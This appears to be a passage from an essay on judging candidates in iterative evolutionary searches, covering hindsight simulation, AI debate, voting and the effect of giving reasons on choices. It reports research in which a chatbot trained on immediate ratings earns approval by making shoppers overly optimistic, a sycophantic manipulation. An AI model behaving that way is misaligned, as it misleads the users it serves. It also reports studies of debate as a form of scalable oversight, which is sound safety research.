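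*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) explains that Picbreeder works without anyone knowing which ancestors a future image will need because its users reward anything that looks interestingly different, which preserves many possible ancestors. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) also attributes Picbreeder's continued supply of new images to the lack of a single objective. Both arguments depend on variety, so they support quick picks by many people with different tastes but give little support to quick picks by a town that always chooses the most slender bridge.

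It also matters which candidates become finalists. In the earlier example, ten rounds of picking raised value by about 2.3 and the next ten undid the gain. If the operator takes ten finalists from the last screen, their values will have a standard deviation of only 0.3. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect judge would gain only about 0.46. But if the program saves the pick from every second round, the finalists will include the tenth pick, which has the full gain of about 2.3. The residents could keep that bridge or breed from it again.

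The main objection to this procedure is that an intermediate candidate can do harm before anyone considers it carefully. A robot could injure someone in round 7, for example, so a search for robots or AI agents needs limits at every step. The operator can test robots only in simulation, deny agents access to real accounts, and check every candidate automatically before it runs. These limits don't require a considered judgement of value, which is the part of the procedure that takes the most effort.

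An automatic check isn't enough by itself. If one candidate in 100 is dangerous and the check catches 95% of those, the chance that at least one gets through in a search of 300 is about 14%, so the containment has to work even when the check fails. A strict check will also discard some harmless candidates that might have led to good ones, but that loss is usually acceptable for a robot that could injure someone.

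### Judging after the outcome

More time doesn't help a judge who has false expectations about the outcome. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people were happy with a chatbot's advice until they learned whether the product met their requirement. To address this, *RLHS* proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

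A shopper who rates a conversation as soon as it ends is partly making a forecast, which the chatbot has influenced. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, s the state of the world, including the products' features, and U(s, z) the benefit she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Her "foresight value" is the average of U(s, z) over what she believes about s. The chatbot can raise it by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic. The "hindsight value" is the average of U(s, z) over what a separate model of the world predicts about s. That model doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to act differently.

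The training works as follows:

1. A simulated shopper asks the chatbot about three products whose features she can't see.
2. She buys one of them or none.
3. A world model, which is a language model without the conversation in its prompt, simulates the outcome. For example, the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows the outcomes compares two such interactions and chooses the better one.
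5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred interaction.

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as both evaluator and world model, and collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. They then tested the chatbots on people and scored every decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. People averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings and −0.16, worse than buying nothing, with the one trained on immediate ratings.

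Some of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Training on shopping alone raised a model's average score on a set of tests for made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. But its score on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667. Training on outcomes may therefore do little to reduce flattery, even when it corrects false claims about televisions.

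If the evaluator sees an independent outcome, a chatbot can't gain by exploiting the shopper's hopes, even when the simulation contains errors. But those errors can still mislead the search. For example, if a simulated crowd never walks in step, every thin footbridge may look steady, and the residents will confidently approve one that sways. *RLHS* also concedes that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

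Simulation is least useful for predicting a person's own later reaction. A program can calculate how a wallpaper pattern repeats across a wall, but it would need a very good model of the woman who evolved the pattern to predict whether she will tire of it. She can pin up a sample for a month instead. It's best to ask for her verdict while she can still change her mind, because people tend to accept things they can't change.

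### Critics and opposing advocates

When neither waiting nor simulation is practical, a judge can use debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

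*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate was particularly good at protecting correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser but only 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over a single adviser was smaller and could have been due to chance.

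In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. Roughly half of the judges began with a false belief. Each read a debate in which both sides had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

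That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is still not much better than a coin toss. Judges' confidence can help an operator decide which verdicts to use. Across the debates and group sessions, judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time. These confident verdicts made up little more than a quarter of the total, so the operator would need another way to settle the rest.

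Presentation can still give one side of a debate an advantage when it faces an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 judges and found that presentation could shift verdicts towards either side. The judges were right more often when the side with the correct answer spoke first.

Arguments for both sides can also fail to help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually right. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, but people who consulted it answered only 71% correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. The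 arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong.

These people had a reason to defer, since they knew the model was usually right. The result still shows why an operator should compare assisted judges with the AI system alone, as well as with unassisted judges. Assisted judges may do better than unassisted ones but worse than they would by accepting the system's answer.

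The form of help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in sentences written by an AI system. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. When the researchers gave people just these sentences, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%.

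They then gave the human checkers different kinds of help. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, they followed it too often. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better without relying on it too much, and combined accuracy reached 91.3%. But as people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. An operator who introduces an assistant therefore has to keep testing whether it helps.

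A shared critique can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four reviewers rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish much, but the critique may have anchored all four reviewers. An operator who treats agreement among judges as a sign of quality could therefore be misled when the judges have all read the same critique.

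It is also uncertain how well these methods will work as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and made others less accurate, so an operator can't assume that a cheaper AI judge will preserve the benefit of debate with human judges.

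Rahman and colleagues' debate sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so debating all 300 bridges would take 55 hours, while debating ten finalists would take under two. Debate is best suited to factual questions, such as whether a bridge will sway, and both advocates should have to show the engineer's measurements. When the candidate is an AI system's answer, another system should criticise it.

### Votes, discussion and agreement between camps

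If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts can cancel out some of the errors. Jain and colleagues' human checkers were 75.1% accurate individually and 80.6% accurate by majority vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, voting after a debate was 62.5% accurate, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. These were the highest accuracies of any method they tried with people. They calculated both figures by regrouping verdicts they already had, so voting requires more judges, but the judges don't have to meet.

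Group discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Carro and colleagues also had people discuss the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Longer discussions might do better, particularly if members know different things, but these judges had all read the same debate.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that discussion can do harm when the judges are alike. Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or false belief about the subject and put seven judges on a panel. When all seven were copies of one model, minority members who held the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed different models and personas, minority members gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong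 ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but made the uniform panels slightly less accurate. People may not behave like these models, but an operator could reasonably look for judges with different backgrounds and collect their private verdicts before anyone speaks.

Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges have. If judges are independent and each is right 57.6% of the time, a majority of three is right about 61% of the time, and a majority of five about 64%. If each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of three is right about 43% of the time. So if most residents wrongly thought that thin bridges were steady, adding voters would make the majority right less often.

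A stricter rule requires agreement between people who usually differ. Suppose 70 residents generally like slender bridges and 30 generally like sturdy ones. Bridge A gets approval from 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 69 residents. Bridge B gets approval from 65% of each group, or 65 residents. Bridge A wins an ordinary vote, but Bridge B wins if each bridge is ranked by its approval in the less favourable group.

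This rule can correct for a taste that only one group has, but not for a mistake both groups make. If neither group can see a bridge sway, they may agree on a dangerous one. The rule also favours candidates that nobody minds over those that some people love, so it suits choosing the town's only bridge better than choosing pictures for a gallery. Whoever divides people into groups has considerable power over the result, so an operator should base the groups on earlier disagreements, before anyone sees the new candidates.

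Discussion remains useful for deciding what the search is for. Residents who disagree about a bridge may discover that some care about upkeep and others about the view, which they would not learn from a vote. They could first discuss these priorities and share the relevant facts, then vote privately on the finalists.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives a serious reason to doubt that more careful thought is desirable whenever there is time for it. In the study, 43 female students rated five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Before rating them, about half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies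 and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home, with nobody watching.

Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a researcher telephoned them to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and what price they would sell it for. On these measures, students who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

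When they chose their posters, the students who had written reasons rated them at least as highly as the other students rated theirs. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons temporarily changed their taste. Students found it easy to say good things about the humorous posters, giving an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each one and 0.92 for disliking it. For the paintings, the figures were 1.59 and 1.20. The students' ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. A few weeks later, the reasons had probably faded, and the students were left with a poster that their usual taste did not favour.

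This is good evidence because people made a real choice and later judged it for themselves. An earlier pair of studies used a weaker standard, agreement with expert opinion. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed their reactions to strawberry jams agreed less with experts than other students did. The same happened when students analysed their reasons for liking or disliking college courses, though the "expert opinion" there was other students' evaluations. But someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't necessarily made a mistake, as Wilson and colleagues point out.

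The poster experiment was small, and the researchers reached only 40 of the students afterwards. Students who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as the explanation predicts, but there were only six of them and the pattern was not statistically reliable. Larger experiments with other kinds of objects would be needed to show how common the effect is. Still, the effect seems too plausible to ignore, especially for a search whose products are meant to be looked at.

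The students who wrote down reasons only put into words what they could already see in the posters, whereas a resident who reads that a bridge sways learns something the picture could not show. Evidence that putting reasons into words can do harm is therefore not evidence against reflecting on new information. It does count against asking people to justify a preference before they give their verdict, in the belief that this makes the preference more trustworthy. People can also give sincere reasons for a choice they never made, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that someone knows why they chose as they did.

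Giving reasons is less likely to mislead people when the important qualities are easy to name. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people probably like for much the same reasons they would state. Knowledge also seems to help. Among students with little education in art, giving reasons lowered satisfaction from 0.21 to −0.54 on the researchers' scale, while among those with more it fell only from 0.14 to −0.02, though the difference between the groups was suggestive rather than conclusive. Earlier studies found that people who attended to their feelings without explaining them did not change their attitudes in the same way.

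More time may not solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which analysing reasons on four occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once. A debate about wallpaper could have a similar effect, because the advocates would concentrate on qualities they could argue about. A pattern that is pleasant to live with, for reasons nobody can state, might lose to one with a clever motif.

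The woman choosing wallpaper should therefore live with the finalists and pick the one she wants, without having to explain why. For the warehouse robot, she should write down her reasons, because falls, loads and repair costs are easy to name and should decide the choice. The footbridge residents have to judge both kinds of quality. They can use the engineer's figures to rule out bridges that sway or cost too much, then look at the rest and choose the one they like, again without having to explain why.
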